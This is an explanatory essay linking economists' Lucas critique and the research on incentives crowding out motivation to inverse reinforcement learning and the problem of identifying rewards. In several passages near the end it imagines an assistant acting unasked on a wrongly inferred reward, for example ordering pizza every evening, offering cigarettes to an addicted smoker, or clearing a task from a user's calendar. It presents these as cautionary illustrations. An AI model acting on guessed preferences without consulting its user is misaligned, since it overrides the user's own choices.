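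Testing every subset quickly becomes impractical, and it makes little sense when the predictors are the pixels of an image. In 2019 Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed *invariant risk minimisation* for such cases. It trains a network to find a representation Φ of the data for which the same final prediction step is the best one in every environment. The practical version minimises

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ ‖∇w Rₑ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

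where Rₑ is the error in environment e. The gradient is zero if rescaling the network's output wouldn't reduce the error there, so λ penalises a network whose output needs different scaling in different places. In their demonstration, the colour of a handwritten digit predicted its label better than its shape did during training, and the link with colour reversed in the test. Ordinary training got 17 per cent of the test digits right, and their method got about 67.

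Later work found that this success doesn't generalise well. Elan Rosenfeld, Pradeep Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski proved in 2021 that, even in a simple linear setting, the method can fail unless there are more environments than misleading features. For nonlinear models, they showed that it can fail badly when the test data differ much from the training data, which is when it would be needed. Pritish Kamath and colleagues showed, also in 2021, that the practical version can miss the invariant predictor even with unlimited data. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz had already compared methods for generalising to new environments on seven collections of images. When they tuned every method with equal care, none beat ordinary training on the pooled data by more than one percentage point.

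## Are people's tastes stable enough to build on?

Methods that search data for stable relations have had limited success. The remedy economists took from Lucas is to assume instead that people's tastes, meaning what they want and how much they would give up to get it, stay the same when policy changes. If a policy does change tastes, a model built on them can fail as the older equations did.

### The case for fixed tastes

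People who listen to a lot of good music come to want more of it, and people who take heroin come to use more of it. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) tried to explain these apparent changes in taste without assuming that tastes change. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which "will be there next year, too, and are the same to all men".

In Stigler and Becker's account, people want music appreciation, rather than concert tickets or hours of listening for their own sake. They produce it from their time and from *consumption capital*, the skill built up by earlier listening.

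Suppose a novice listener values an hour of their time at €20 and gets one unit of appreciation from an hour of music. A unit then costs them €20. After a year of concerts they get two units from an hour, so a unit costs €10. If halving the cost makes them want 2.8 times as many units, they will listen for 40 per cent more hours, although they value a unit of appreciation the same as before.

Each dose of heroin, by contrast, weakens the effect of later doses. Suppose tolerance halves the euphoria from a dose, so that euphoria costs twice as much. A user who then cuts euphoria by only 29 per cent will need 41 per cent more heroin. A tax on heroin would reduce this user's consumption only slightly, whereas a tax on a beneficial habit such as music would greatly reduce spending on it.

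Stigler and Becker thought predictions like these justified their approach. An economist can explain anything by saying tastes have changed, but an explanation based on prices and incomes has to obey the laws of demand. They admitted that nobody could prove their thesis directly, and asked economists to judge it by its usefulness.

Fixed tastes in this sense don't make ordinary demand curves invariant. If a city halves concert prices for two years and then restores them, more residents will buy tickets at the old price than before, because they will have become better listeners. The invariant parameters are the value people put on appreciation and the rate at which listening builds it up. An economist who relied on ticket sales recorded at a constant price would learn little about that rate, and would predict that the subsidy's effects end with the subsidy.

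### The case that policies shape tastes

Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, argued that markets and other economic institutions change people's values and personalities as well as their opportunities. Preferences are endogenous if the institutions an economist is studying help to form them. Bowles defined preferences broadly, as reasons for behaviour, including values, habits, addictions and ways of seeing a situation. A change in behaviour that is only a response to different incentives is not a change in preferences, but if the new behaviour persists where those incentives are absent, preferences have probably changed.

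Bowles cited an experiment in which Paul Breer and Edwin Locke gave people various tasks for less than four hours without mentioning family or way of life. The participants' attitudes on these apparently unrelated subjects changed too. Bowles also used Leon Festinger's example of a factory worker who is promoted to foreman, finds that giving orders conflicts with the opinions he held as a worker, and adopts the opinions of other foremen. Bowles admitted that the evidence for most of the effects he described would not convince a confirmed sceptic.

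Stigler and Becker disagree with Bowles partly about words. A listener's growing love of music counts as accumulated capital for Stigler and Becker and as a changed preference for Bowles. Either way, a forecaster needs to know how the policy will affect it.

Rust concedes that there may be no parameters that stay the same under every policy. One of his reasons was the stigma of claiming welfare, and another came from his own work on disability benefits. When the Reagan administration audited large numbers of claimants and suggested that many were impostors, new applications fell dramatically. Rust found that his models could explain the whole fall only if claiming had become more shameful.

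Stigler and Becker explained fashion by a constant taste for social distinction, since a person's distinction depends partly on how other people behave. One could similarly say that the government lowered claimants' standing while their desire for standing stayed the same. But that would not help an economist forecast how far a planned campaign would lower their standing.

Heckman replied to Rust that economists do have structural models of how preferences evolve. Rust doubted that anyone knows what the fixed parameters in such models would be. He warned that if structural modellers can't justify calling their parameters invariant, someone will eventually criticize their models as Lucas criticized the forecasters' models.

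One way to test for stability is to measure the same people more than once. Bowles cites work by Benjamin Bloom that found a range of personality traits to be stable over time. In a 2017 study, Renato Frey and colleagues gave a large group of adults 39 measures of risk-taking and retested some of them six months later. People's descriptions of their own willingness to take risks were fairly stable, but their choices between gambles were much less so. Experience can also have lasting effects. Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel found in 2011 that Americans who had lived through poor stock returns took fewer financial risks, sometimes decades later.

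These studies did not test whether a policy changes people's tastes. Cases where someone introduced an incentive and then removed it provide more useful evidence.

### A fine that made parents later

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports such an experiment, run in ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at four, and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late pickups. Six centres, chosen at random, then began fining parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child collected more than ten minutes late. A babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. At the start of week 17 the centres cancelled the fine without explanation. The table gives the average number of late pickups per centre per week, calculated from the counts for each centre.

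| Weeks | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–8, fine in force | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| 9–12, fine in force | 17.6 | 9.1 |
| 13–16, fine in force | 19.5 | 9.5 |
| 17–20, fine withdrawn | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late pickups more than doubled after six centres began fining parents for them, and they stayed at that level for the four weeks after the fine ended. A model in which parents weigh the convenience of arriving late against its cost in money would have predicted a fall during the fine and a return to the old level afterwards. The study covered only ten centres in one part of one city, but late pickups rose at all six that introduced the fine.

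An earlier Swiss study looked at a payment instead of a fine. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) describes how the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste site in their area. In one survey of 305 people, 50.8 per cent would accept the site without compensation and 24.6 per cent with compensation. In another, of 206 people, acceptance fell from 41.0 to 27.4 per cent. The size of the payment made no difference. These were survey answers, and people may decide differently when the money is real.

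### Direct and indirect effects

Economists call this *crowding out*, the weakening of other motives for an act when someone attaches a payment or penalty to it. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, express it in a simple model of a person deciding how much to contribute to a public project. With everything measured so that one more euro of payment directly brings out one more hour of work, the contribution is

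a = φ + λ₀  without a payment

a = φ + s + λ₀(1 + λc + λm s)  with a payment of s an hour

Here φ is what the person gains from the project itself, and λ₀ is the strength of the person's other motives, such as duty or the pleasure of helping. The direct effect of the payment is s. The payment also has an indirect effect through the other motives. Its mere existence changes them by the proportion λc, and each euro changes them by a further proportion λm. Economists usually assume that λc and λm are zero, so the effects of money and of other motives add up.

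Suppose a town wants residents to help clear a park, with φ = 1, λ₀ = 6, λc = −0.5 and λm = 0. Unpaid residents work 7 hours a month. If the town offers €2 an hour, the money adds 2 hours but weakens their other motives by half, which removes 3, so residents work 6 hours. A model without the indirect effect predicts 9 hours, so it wrongly predicts an increase. An offer of €5 an hour raises the total to 9 hours, but that model predicts 12.

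Data from towns that already pay would not reveal the mistake. If those towns raise the payment from €4 to €6, hours rise from 8 to 10, and an economist who fits these data perfectly will correctly conclude that each extra euro adds an hour. That relation is invariant to changes in the size of an existing payment but not to the introduction of one, which is what the first town is planning.

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes estimated both kinds of crowding out using an experiment by Bernd Irlenbusch and Gabriele Ruchala. German students could contribute to a common fund, and in some conditions the largest contributor won a bonus. Without a bonus, selfish players would have contributed 25 units, but the average was 37. With a high bonus, selfish players would have contributed 50 units and the average was 53, so the students' extra generosity had almost disappeared. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes calculated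 that each unit of bonus raised contributions by 0.31 instead of 0.42, and that having any bonus at all removed about 21 per cent of the effect of social motives. They assumed that contributions rise linearly with the bonus.

Gneezy and Rustichini found a similar pattern in a test of 50 questions. They paid every participant 60 shekels. One group got nothing extra for correct answers, and others got 0.10, 1 or 3 shekels for each. The group that got 0.10 shekels did worst.

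### How often do incentives backfire?

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes reviewed 50 economic experiments with more than 26,000 participants from 36 countries. Incentives more often weakened people's other motives, an effect called crowding out, but in 31 per cent of the studies they strengthened them. In one of these, Colombian villagers shared an imaginary natural resource. They took 44 per cent less than selfish players would have when there was no penalty, and 55 per cent less when there was a small fine.

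These proportions probably don't apply to the economy as a whole. The experiments mostly involve sharing or cooperation, where people have social motives that an incentive could weaken or strengthen. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes note that the results have little bearing on shopping or on cleaning hotel rooms.

To test whether rewards change people's interest in an activity they enjoy, psychologists typically reward some participants for doing it, then leave everyone free to continue and record how long they do. Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 such studies in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999). Rewards for merely taking part reduced later free-time activity by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing by 0.36, and rewards for doing well by 0.28. At 0.40, the average rewarded person continues for less time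 than about two thirds of unrewarded people. Praise increased later activity by 0.33 standard deviations. Rewards had smaller effects on how interesting people said the task was, at −0.15 for taking part and −0.17 for finishing.

Other psychologists disagreed. Judy Cameron and David Pierce concluded in 1994 that the harm was limited and easy to prevent. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, called their analysis seriously flawed. *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation* re-examined the studies and found that rewards are not harmful in general, and that they increase later activity on dull tasks. The formula for the park suggests why the kind of task matters. The indirect effect is proportional to λ₀, so a payment has nothing to crowd out if people have no other motive to do the task.

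Blood donation is a good place to look for crowding out, because donors have traditionally given blood without pay. In *Will There Be Blood?*, Lacetera, Macis and Slonim (2012) analysed nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and ran a field experiment. They found that rewards increased donations, whereas Richard Titmuss had argued in the early 1970s that payment would undermine donors' motives. Larger rewards had larger effects, and the share of would-be donors who were ineligible did not rise. Macis adds that the field studies that could check for less usable blood found no sign of it.

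A substantial part of the increase came from donors who left nearby drives that offered no reward. If the Red Cross introduced the same reward everywhere, those donors would have no reason to switch, so an estimate from single drives would exaggerate the gain in the total supply. The direct effect outweighed the indirect effect, but the response still isn't invariant to a national scheme.

The day-care result has not always been replicated either. When a French city fined late parents, lateness fell. In online surveys, people who imagined being late parents also said a fine would make them more punctual and they would return to their old habits once it ended.

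### Changed tastes or new information?

An incentive can weaken people's willingness to act without changing their tastes. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole modeled two ways this can happen, one in 2003 and the other in 2006. In the first, an employer knows more than a worker about how unpleasant a task is, so the worker takes the offer of a bonus as a sign that the task is unpleasant. In the second, people like to be thought generous. Someone who gives blood without payment looks generous, but observers can't tell whether a paid donor cares about patients or about the money. Payment therefore makes donors look less generous, and some may stop giving even though they care as much about patients, money and reputation as before.

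Gneezy and Rustichini showed that their own results could be explained in a similar way. The parents' contract did not specify what would happen if they were late. In a simplified version of their argument, a parent values a late pickup at 15 shekels and would regard the child's expulsion as a loss of 1,000 shekels. The parent thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the centre will expel the child for a late pickup, so the expected cost of being late is 20 shekels and the parent arrives on time. Then the centre introduces a fine of 10 shekels. The parent concludes that the owner is mild and that a fine is the worst that can happen, and starts to arrive late. When the fine ends, the parent still believes that the owner is mild and keeps arriving late, since being late now costs nothing. The values the parent places on a late pickup and on expulsion stay the same throughout.

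The French city's fine fits this account, because the city kept expulsion as a last resort, so parents had no reason to think a fine was the worst that could happen. But the city also involved parents in designing the scheme, explained the trouble lateness caused staff, and based the fine on income and the length of the delay, and any of these may have mattered.

Gneezy and Rustichini's other explanation is that the fine changed what lateness meant. Parents had seen the teacher who stayed behind as generous, and felt they should not take advantage of her. Once the centre charged for lateness, they saw her staying as a service they could buy as often as they liked, and still saw it that way when the price fell to zero. Gneezy and Rustichini concluded that they could not rule out either explanation from their data.

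An experiment can separate the effect of a price change from the effect of the message it sends. Perino, Panzone and Swanson (2011), in *Crowding-in, crowding-out and over-crowding*, did this in a large supermarket chain with shoppers who preferred products with a larger carbon footprint. A subsidy for the cleaner variety was less effective when the researchers presented it as an intervention than when they presented the same price change neutrally. They point out that shop prices change routinely, so shoppers would infer little from a small change on its own.

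An experimenter can test the reputation account by varying who is watching. Dan Ariely, Anat Bracha and Stephan Meier had people press keys to earn donations for charity, and found that also paying them raised effort much more in private than in public. To test whether parents learn something about the owner from a fine, an experimenter could hold a public lottery to decide which centres must charge it. Parents could not then infer anything about an owner from the fine. If they still arrived late more often, something else would have to explain it, such as a change in how they see lateness.

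Bowles and Polanía-Reyes distinguish *state-dependent* preferences, where an incentive affects which of a person's existing motives matter in the situation, from *endogenous* ones, where it changes the motives themselves. Withdrawing the incentive might seem the obvious way to tell which has happened. Their example is their own move to Italy, where they both started eating much more pasta. If they went back to potatoes or arepas on returning home, they had only been responding to the place, but if they kept eating pasta, their tastes had changed.

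Suppose the town with the park pays residents €2 an hour for a year and then stops. If the payment suppressed their other motives only while it lasted, they go back to working 7 hours a month. If it halved those motives for good, they work 4 hours, and the town would have done better not to pay at all. A trial that ends on the day the payment ends would measure 6 hours in both cases.

However, behaviour can persist without any change in tastes, as in the day-care example, where the parent's belief persisted. Janssen and Mendys-Kamphorst (2004), in *The Price of a Price*, modelled a society of altruists and egoists who all want social approval. In their model, withdrawing a payment does not restore the norm of contributing and may reduce contributions further. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes also accept that their evidence for endogenous preferences usually allows other explanations.

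Studies of blood donors show that an incentive can raise or lower donations even after it ends. Lacetera and Macis (2012), in *Time for Blood*, studied a law that gives donors paid leave from work, and found that donors continued to give more often after they were no longer eligible for the leave. Stigler and Becker could attribute this to experience, if practised donors find giving blood easier. But Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, in *Rewarding Altruism?*, report that people who received a surprise reward were less likely to donate afterwards than people who received none.

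A better test follows people into a new situation, as Bowles's definition of preferences suggests. Parents who had paid the fine in Haifa and then moved their child to another centre would know nothing about the new owner. If they had learned from the fine only that their old owner was mild, they would be punctual again at first. If they had come to see lateness as a service, they would probably keep that view at the new centre. Observing new families at the old centre would also help, since they would have no experience of the fine. Gneezy and Rustichini watched the same families for only four weeks after the fine ended, so their data can't provide either test.

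If parents only learned something about the owner, Lucas's remedy still works. The economist must add parents' beliefs about the owner to the model, as Lucas added firms' beliefs about future tax credits, and can then forecast that a believable threat of expulsion would reduce lateness. If the fine changed the parents' attitude, the threat might still work, but to forecast what happens after it is lifted, the economist would need a separate theory of how attitudes form.

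Changed tastes also make it harder to say whether a policy was good. Suppose a daycare's fine for late pickup permanently removed parents' guilt. They would now see being late as a convenience they had paid for, though by their old standards it would still be bad behavior. Bowles concluded that an economist who ignores such changes can't evaluate a policy coherently. Any system that learns what its users want while influencing those wants has the same problem.

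## What has to stay fixed when a machine learns a reward and then acts on it?

A machine that infers people's tastes from their behaviour could get them wrong and act on its mistake, even if those tastes never changed. In Lucas's critique, an economist fits equations to people's choices and a government uses those equations to choose a policy. A reward learner does both, fitting an observation model to what people chose and then changing the conditions in which they choose.

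A reward learner can experiment more easily than Lucas's economist could. A phone assistant can reorder a menu for an evening to see what happens, but nobody can do that with a national tax. However, the reward learner has more to find out because it acts on people's behalf. It has to know what would be good for them as well as what they would choose, while Lucas's economist mainly had to forecast what firms and households would do.

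### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

Economists were estimating hidden rewards from behaviour years before computer scientists named the task. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) studied the engine-replacement decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Rust acknowledged that few people would take much interest in Zurcher or his engines, but chose them as a simple, concrete case for trying out a method.

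Every month Zurcher looked at a bus's mileage and either kept the engine or replaced it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice*, a textbook chapter, writes the cost of keeping an engine with mileage x as θx, since older engines need more maintenance, and gives replacement a fixed cost, C. If Zurcher considered only this month's costs and followed the Boltzmann rule, then

ln [P(replace) / P(keep)] = θx − C

The left side is the *log-odds* of replacing the engine, which is zero when both choices are equally likely. Suppose θ is 0.02 per thousand miles and C is 6 (both invented numbers). At 200,000 miles the log-odds are −2, so Zurcher replaces 12 per cent of such engines. At 300,000 miles he replaces half.

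To forecast how many engines the company will order next year, you only need the recorded replacement rate at each mileage. If engines become cheaper, those rates will be out of date, but someone who knows θ and C can work out the new ones. For example, if the lower price cuts C from 6 to 5, the rate at 200,000 miles rises to 27 per cent.

Zurcher presumably thought about later months too, because a new engine saves maintenance for years. Rust's model therefore adds to each option the value of the months that follow it. For each guess at θ and C, the computer solves for those future values, calculates how likely Zurcher's recorded choices would have been, then tries a better guess.

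Whether Zurcher looked ahead matters to anyone who wants to influence him. A one-month discount on engines would make him hurry to buy if he did, but otherwise he would treat it like a permanent price cut. Rust concluded that the data "clearly reject" the idea that Zurcher ignored the future, but the p-value was 0.053. Ferrall (2021), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, corrected two kinds of error in the original analysis and got 0.078. So a model in which Zurcher never thought past the current month fits the garage's records nearly as well as one in which he planned far ahead.

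Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the same kind of record. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine searches for the *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the most reward over time. Inverse reinforcement learning works back from a policy to the reward behind it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out methods for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They wanted the reward because it is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). The two fields have stayed close enough that econirl's documentation page *Bus engine replacement* (2026) compares estimators on simulated records from Zurcher's problem.

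Ng and Russell's reason for learning a reward follows the same logic as Lucas's remedy. A machine that copies a driver's behaviour learns something like Zurcher's replacement rates, which hold only under the old conditions. If it instead learns what the driver is trying to achieve, it can work out how to drive on a new road. For this to work, the reward must stay the same when the machine acts, and the machine must have separated the reward from everything else that produced the behaviour. That separation is hard even when tastes never change.

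### Pizza above salad

Like the assistant that always listed pasta first, an assistant that has always listed pizza above salad can't separate taste from position. Suppose its user has chosen pizza on 70 per cent of evenings. The log-odds of pizza are ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Let v be how much more the user values pizza than salad, and let p be the boost that a dish gets from being at the top of the list. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1,

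log-odds of pizza with pizza on top = v + p

log-odds of pizza with salad on top = v − p

The old records determine that v + p = 0.85, and nothing else. Each row of the table fits them perfectly.

| Explanation | v | p | Pizza chosen, pizza on top | Pizza chosen, salad on top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste only | 0.85 | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| Taste and position equally | 0.42 | 0.42 | 70% | 50% |
| Position only | 0 | 0.85 | 70% | 30% |
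| User prefers salad | −0.65 | 1.50 | 70% | 10% |

If the assistant starts ordering dinner by itself, pizza is the right choice in the top two rows and the wrong one in the last. More data from the old list can't help it decide, because the list only gives an estimate of v + p. The standard error of that estimate falls from 0.22 after 100 evenings to 0.02 after 10,000, but v could still be anything.

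The assistant can quickly separate taste from position by changing the order. Suppose it puts salad on top for 50 evenings and the user picks pizza on 25 of them. Then the estimate of v − p is zero, so taste and position each account for 0.42 of the original 0.85. With 100 evenings of old data, the standard error of v is now 0.18. Another 9,900 evenings under the old order would only reduce it to 0.14, so they would help far less than the 50 evenings under the new order did.

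This calculation assumes that the top position gives any dish the same boost. A different account also fits both orders exactly. In this account, the user reads only the first line on 20 per cent of evenings and orders whatever is there. On the other evenings they read the whole list and choose pizza 62.5 per cent of the time. Pizza's share is then 70 per cent when it is on top and 50 per cent when salad is, but v is 0.51 instead of 0.42. The difference hardly matters for some decisions. If the app showed the dishes side by side, with no top position, the user would choose pizza 60 per cent of the time under the first account and 62.5 per cent under the second.

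A learner that doesn't know which options a person noticed can make much worse errors. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who notices only an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy wrapping and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, bigger packet will infer that the shopper likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

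Freedman and her co-authors also simulated people who demonstrated routes across a grid containing lava. In most of the random cases, the robot's mistakes about which routes the person had considered made no difference to how it eventually behaved, but the exceptions could be severe. The largest losses came when the person had never considered the best route, which the robot thought they had rejected, and had considered other routes that the robot left out. In another test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, which excluded a route that avoided the lava altogether. The robot learned a badly wrong reward from the route the person showed it.

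### Different wants behind the same choices

Varying the conditions can separate taste from position because both accounts assume that the user is trying, however carelessly, to get the better dish. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption. They define a *planner* as whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour, so an observation model is a guess about someone's planner. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward.

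The user who chooses pizza 70 per cent of the time may want pizza and tend to pick what they want. They may instead want salad, with v and p both reversed in sign, and tend to pick what they don't want. Or they may want nothing and follow a fixed habit. All three accounts predict the same choice on every evening and under both orders, so no test of accuracy can separate them. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a learner that can't rule out any planner might incur at least half the maximum possible loss, whatever it does.

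When theories fit equally well, the usual choice is the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing the sign of both adds almost nothing to the program, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's wants from their exact opposite. Some absurd accounts are among the simplest, such as a reward of 1 for whatever the person does. A realistic account needs much more detail, because its planner has to include the size of each of the person's biases. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argued informally that realistic accounts are more complex and labelled the claim a conjecture. Their results also depend on using a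 "reasonable" programming language.

Nobody believes that the user is trying to avoid the dish they want. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions about each other that they didn't learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* and think a reward learner needs some built in. It is plausible to assume that people mostly try to get what they want, but a machine that assumes this could still explain the user's behavior in ways that lead to opposite actions.

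Suppose the assistant has tried both orders and knows that v and p are both 0.42. With pizza on top, the user still picks salad on 30 per cent of evenings. They might always want pizza a little more and sometimes choose carelessly. Or their wants might vary, so that 0.42 is only the average gap and they usually pick salad on evenings when they would enjoy it more. The Boltzmann rule describes both cases equally well.

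The assistant considers ordering pizza every evening without asking. If the salads were mistakes, this makes the user better off by 0.3 × 0.42, or 0.13 an evening. If they reflected the user's mood, it makes the user worse off by about 0.48 an evening, because on many salad evenings the user wanted salad much more than pizza. The assistant can't tell which is true from any record of choices from lists. It could learn more by asking, or by sending the pizza and seeing how often the user cancels it.

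Steinhardt and Evans (2017) gave a starker example. Bob is a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment were available, perhaps because he is in denial about his health or expects to relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behavior accurately under a wide range of conditions, but an assistant that acted on it would offer him cigarettes. Steinhardt and Evans think most people would judge that Bob is addicted, based on their experience of addiction rather than any pattern in his choices. One idea they mention is to rely on what people choose after long reflection, though this remains difficult to turn into a workable algorithm.

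A model that forecast accurately under every tax rule the government might adopt would have been enough for Lucas's economist, but equally accurate forecasts of Bob's behaviour would not be enough for an assistant to work out what to do for him.

### When is it harmless not to know the exact reward?

A learner that can't determine the exact reward can still know enough to act. If two rewards rank every possible policy in the same order, it makes no difference which one a machine tries to maximise. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two rewards give the same ranking only when a combination of three changes can turn one into the other.

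A learner that assumes the wrong β gets every reward wrong by the same positive factor, so it still ranks the dishes correctly.

Another is *potential shaping*, which replaces the reward R₁ for moving from state s to state s′ by action a with

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ assigns any number you like to each state, and γ is the discount factor, the weight that the person gives to next month relative to this month. The added terms work like a loan on neutral terms. Someone with γ = 0.99 counts €101.01 next month as €100 now, so lending €100 on those terms neither attracts nor repels them. Adding or removing such loans therefore changes none of their choices.

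The last change moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose two drivers can each take the motorway, which is worth 1 to them after the toll, or a back road that makes them late on 10 per cent of trips. The first driver values the back road at 2 when on time and −3 when late, which averages 1.5. The second doesn't mind being late and values it at 1.5 either way. If both follow the Boltzmann rule, each takes the back road on 62 per cent of trips.

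| Share of trips by the back road | Driver who hates being late | Driver who doesn't mind |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 62% | 62% |
| The motorway toll rises by 0.5 | 73% | 73% |
| Roadworks make the back road late on half of trips | 18% | 62% |

A satnav trained on these trips can't tell the drivers apart. It can still predict their response to a higher toll, because the toll doesn't affect how often the back road causes delays, but it can't predict their response to roadworks. If it keeps sending the punctual driver down the back road once the roadworks start, it will be acting on the wrong reward.

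Economists have studied this distinction in models like Rust's. Choices alone don't identify these models without further restrictions on payoffs, but the effects of a particular change can still be identified in some cases, as Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) explain in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*. They analysed changes to payoffs and to the available options, and illustrated the results with firms entering and leaving a market and farmers choosing how to use land. In both cases, the data identify the effects of some changes but not others. An earlier version, Scott, Souza-Rodrigues and Kalouptsidi (2016), *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, describes the conditions for identification as easy to check, so a planner can find out in advance whether the existing data are sufficient.

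If they don't, they may still narrow the answer. *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, shows how to calculate the range of effects that the data allow. In the satnav example, if we know only that the driver doesn't prefer being late, we can conclude that they will take the back road on at most 62 per cent of trips during the roadworks. If we also know that arriving on time by that road is worth no more than 2 to them, we can conclude that they will take it on at least 18 per cent.

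Skalse and Abate reached a pessimistic conclusion about Ng and Russell's hope that learned rewards transfer. A reward learned by watching someone in one environment will still be valid when the person starts from a different place. But under the standard observation models, it isn't guaranteed to be valid when the consequences of actions or the discount factor change.

### Watching people under several sets of conditions

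The satnav could solve its problem by watching the driver during the roadworks. Let a be the value of arriving on time by the back road and b the value of arriving late. The driver's choices before and during the roadworks give

0.9a + 0.1b = 1.5

0.5a + 0.5b = −0.5

and the only solution is a = 2 and b = −3. Small changes in conditions help much less. If the roadworks raised the chance of being late only from 10 to 11 per cent, the log-odds would fall from 0.50 to 0.45, and the satnav would need more than ten thousand trips under each condition to measure the difference reliably.

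The *dynamics* of an environment are the rules that determine what each action leads to. Earlier work showed that expert demonstrations under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can be enough to identify a reward. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) asked which dynamics a learner should choose when each demonstration by a human expert is expensive. A robotics lab, for example, can easily change the weight or friction of an object, but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration.

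Their method first cycles through the available dynamics until it has a rough estimate of the reward. From then on, it calculates how much a demonstration under each set of dynamics would reveal about the parts of the reward that remain uncertain, and chooses the most informative set. In the pizza example, a hundred evenings with pizza on top of the list determine v + p fairly well but leave v − p completely open, so the method would put salad on top the next evening.

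Villin and colleagues proved that, once the estimate is good enough, the loss from acting on the learned reward falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, however many sets of dynamics there are to choose from. Dynamics outside that collection add an error that more demonstrations can't remove. It comes from any part of the reward that matters in the new environment but didn't affect behaviour in the old ones. For example, the driver's dislike of being late would have had no effect if the back road had never caused a delay.

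They tested the method on randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. Each learner saw 100 demonstrations by a simulated expert, drawn from ten sets of dynamics, and then had to act under 1,000 new ones. The table gives the largest loss under any of the new dynamics, multiplied by 100. "Evenly varied" means all ten training sets differed from one another to a similar degree.

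| What the learner did | Evenly varied dynamics | Unevenly varied dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Learned a reward, choosing the most informative dynamics from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Learned a reward, cycling through all ten | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Learned a reward under one set of dynamics | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copied the expert's behaviour under one set | 15.1 | 20.0 |

A reward learned under one set of dynamics did worse in new environments than copying the expert. Ng and Russell's claim that the reward is the transferable part therefore failed here for learners with only one kind of data, but it held for learners that had seen the expert under varied conditions. Choosing those conditions carefully made little difference when they were all about equally different, but a good deal when some were redundant and others were unusual.

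In a second test, the expert walked through mazes towards three goals of different value. By choosing from 100 mazes, the method learned as much from 20 demonstrations as a learner that cycled through the mazes learned from 100. It often chose mazes with no path to any goal, where the expert's random wandering showed that no reachable square was worth more than any other.

These experiments are much simpler than learning what people want. The environments are small, and the learner knows their dynamics exactly. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the expert acts optimally apart from a known amount of noise. Villin and colleagues extended their guarantees to experts who do not act this way, with an extra error proportional to how poorly the expert performs. A person may also behave differently because the assistant keeps changing the available options, which no simulated expert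 did.

### Is the most accurate model of behaviour the safest choice?

Even if most of these mistakes come from crude observation models, the most accurate model of human behaviour may not be the safest one for inferring a reward. That depends on where you measure accuracy and on how the model's errors affect the reward. For a machine that only predicts, choosing the most accurate model is sensible.

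Average accuracy can favour the wrong account of what someone wants. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person simply enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100, but small errors in how it represents the person's plan could bring it below 99. If a shortcut to the goal then appeared, the model that fitted better would predict that the person would continue the boring task, and a machine using that model to help would give the person more of it.

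Steinhardt and Evans accept that it is reasonable to expect the right model to predict better eventually, because it should get finer details right, such as which boring tasks the person chooses. But they give a discouraging precedent from language research. Models that only look at the preceding words predicted words better than models that represent the tree structure of sentences, although linguists had expected the opposite.

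They also ran a simulation in which a learner watches Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last. If the learner assumes that Alice is rational apart from random noise, by day six it is very confident that she doesn't care about the task. A learner that allows for procrastination never reaches that conclusion.

Alice could care a lot about the task and still put it off. Suppose the work takes effort she values at 1 and brings a later result she values at 3, but she gives everything after today half weight. Working today seems to her to be worth −1 + 1.5, or 0.5. Working tomorrow seems to be worth half of 3 − 1, or 1, so she puts it off every day until the deadline. An assistant that cleared the task from her calendar on day six would deprive her of a result she valued at three times the effort.

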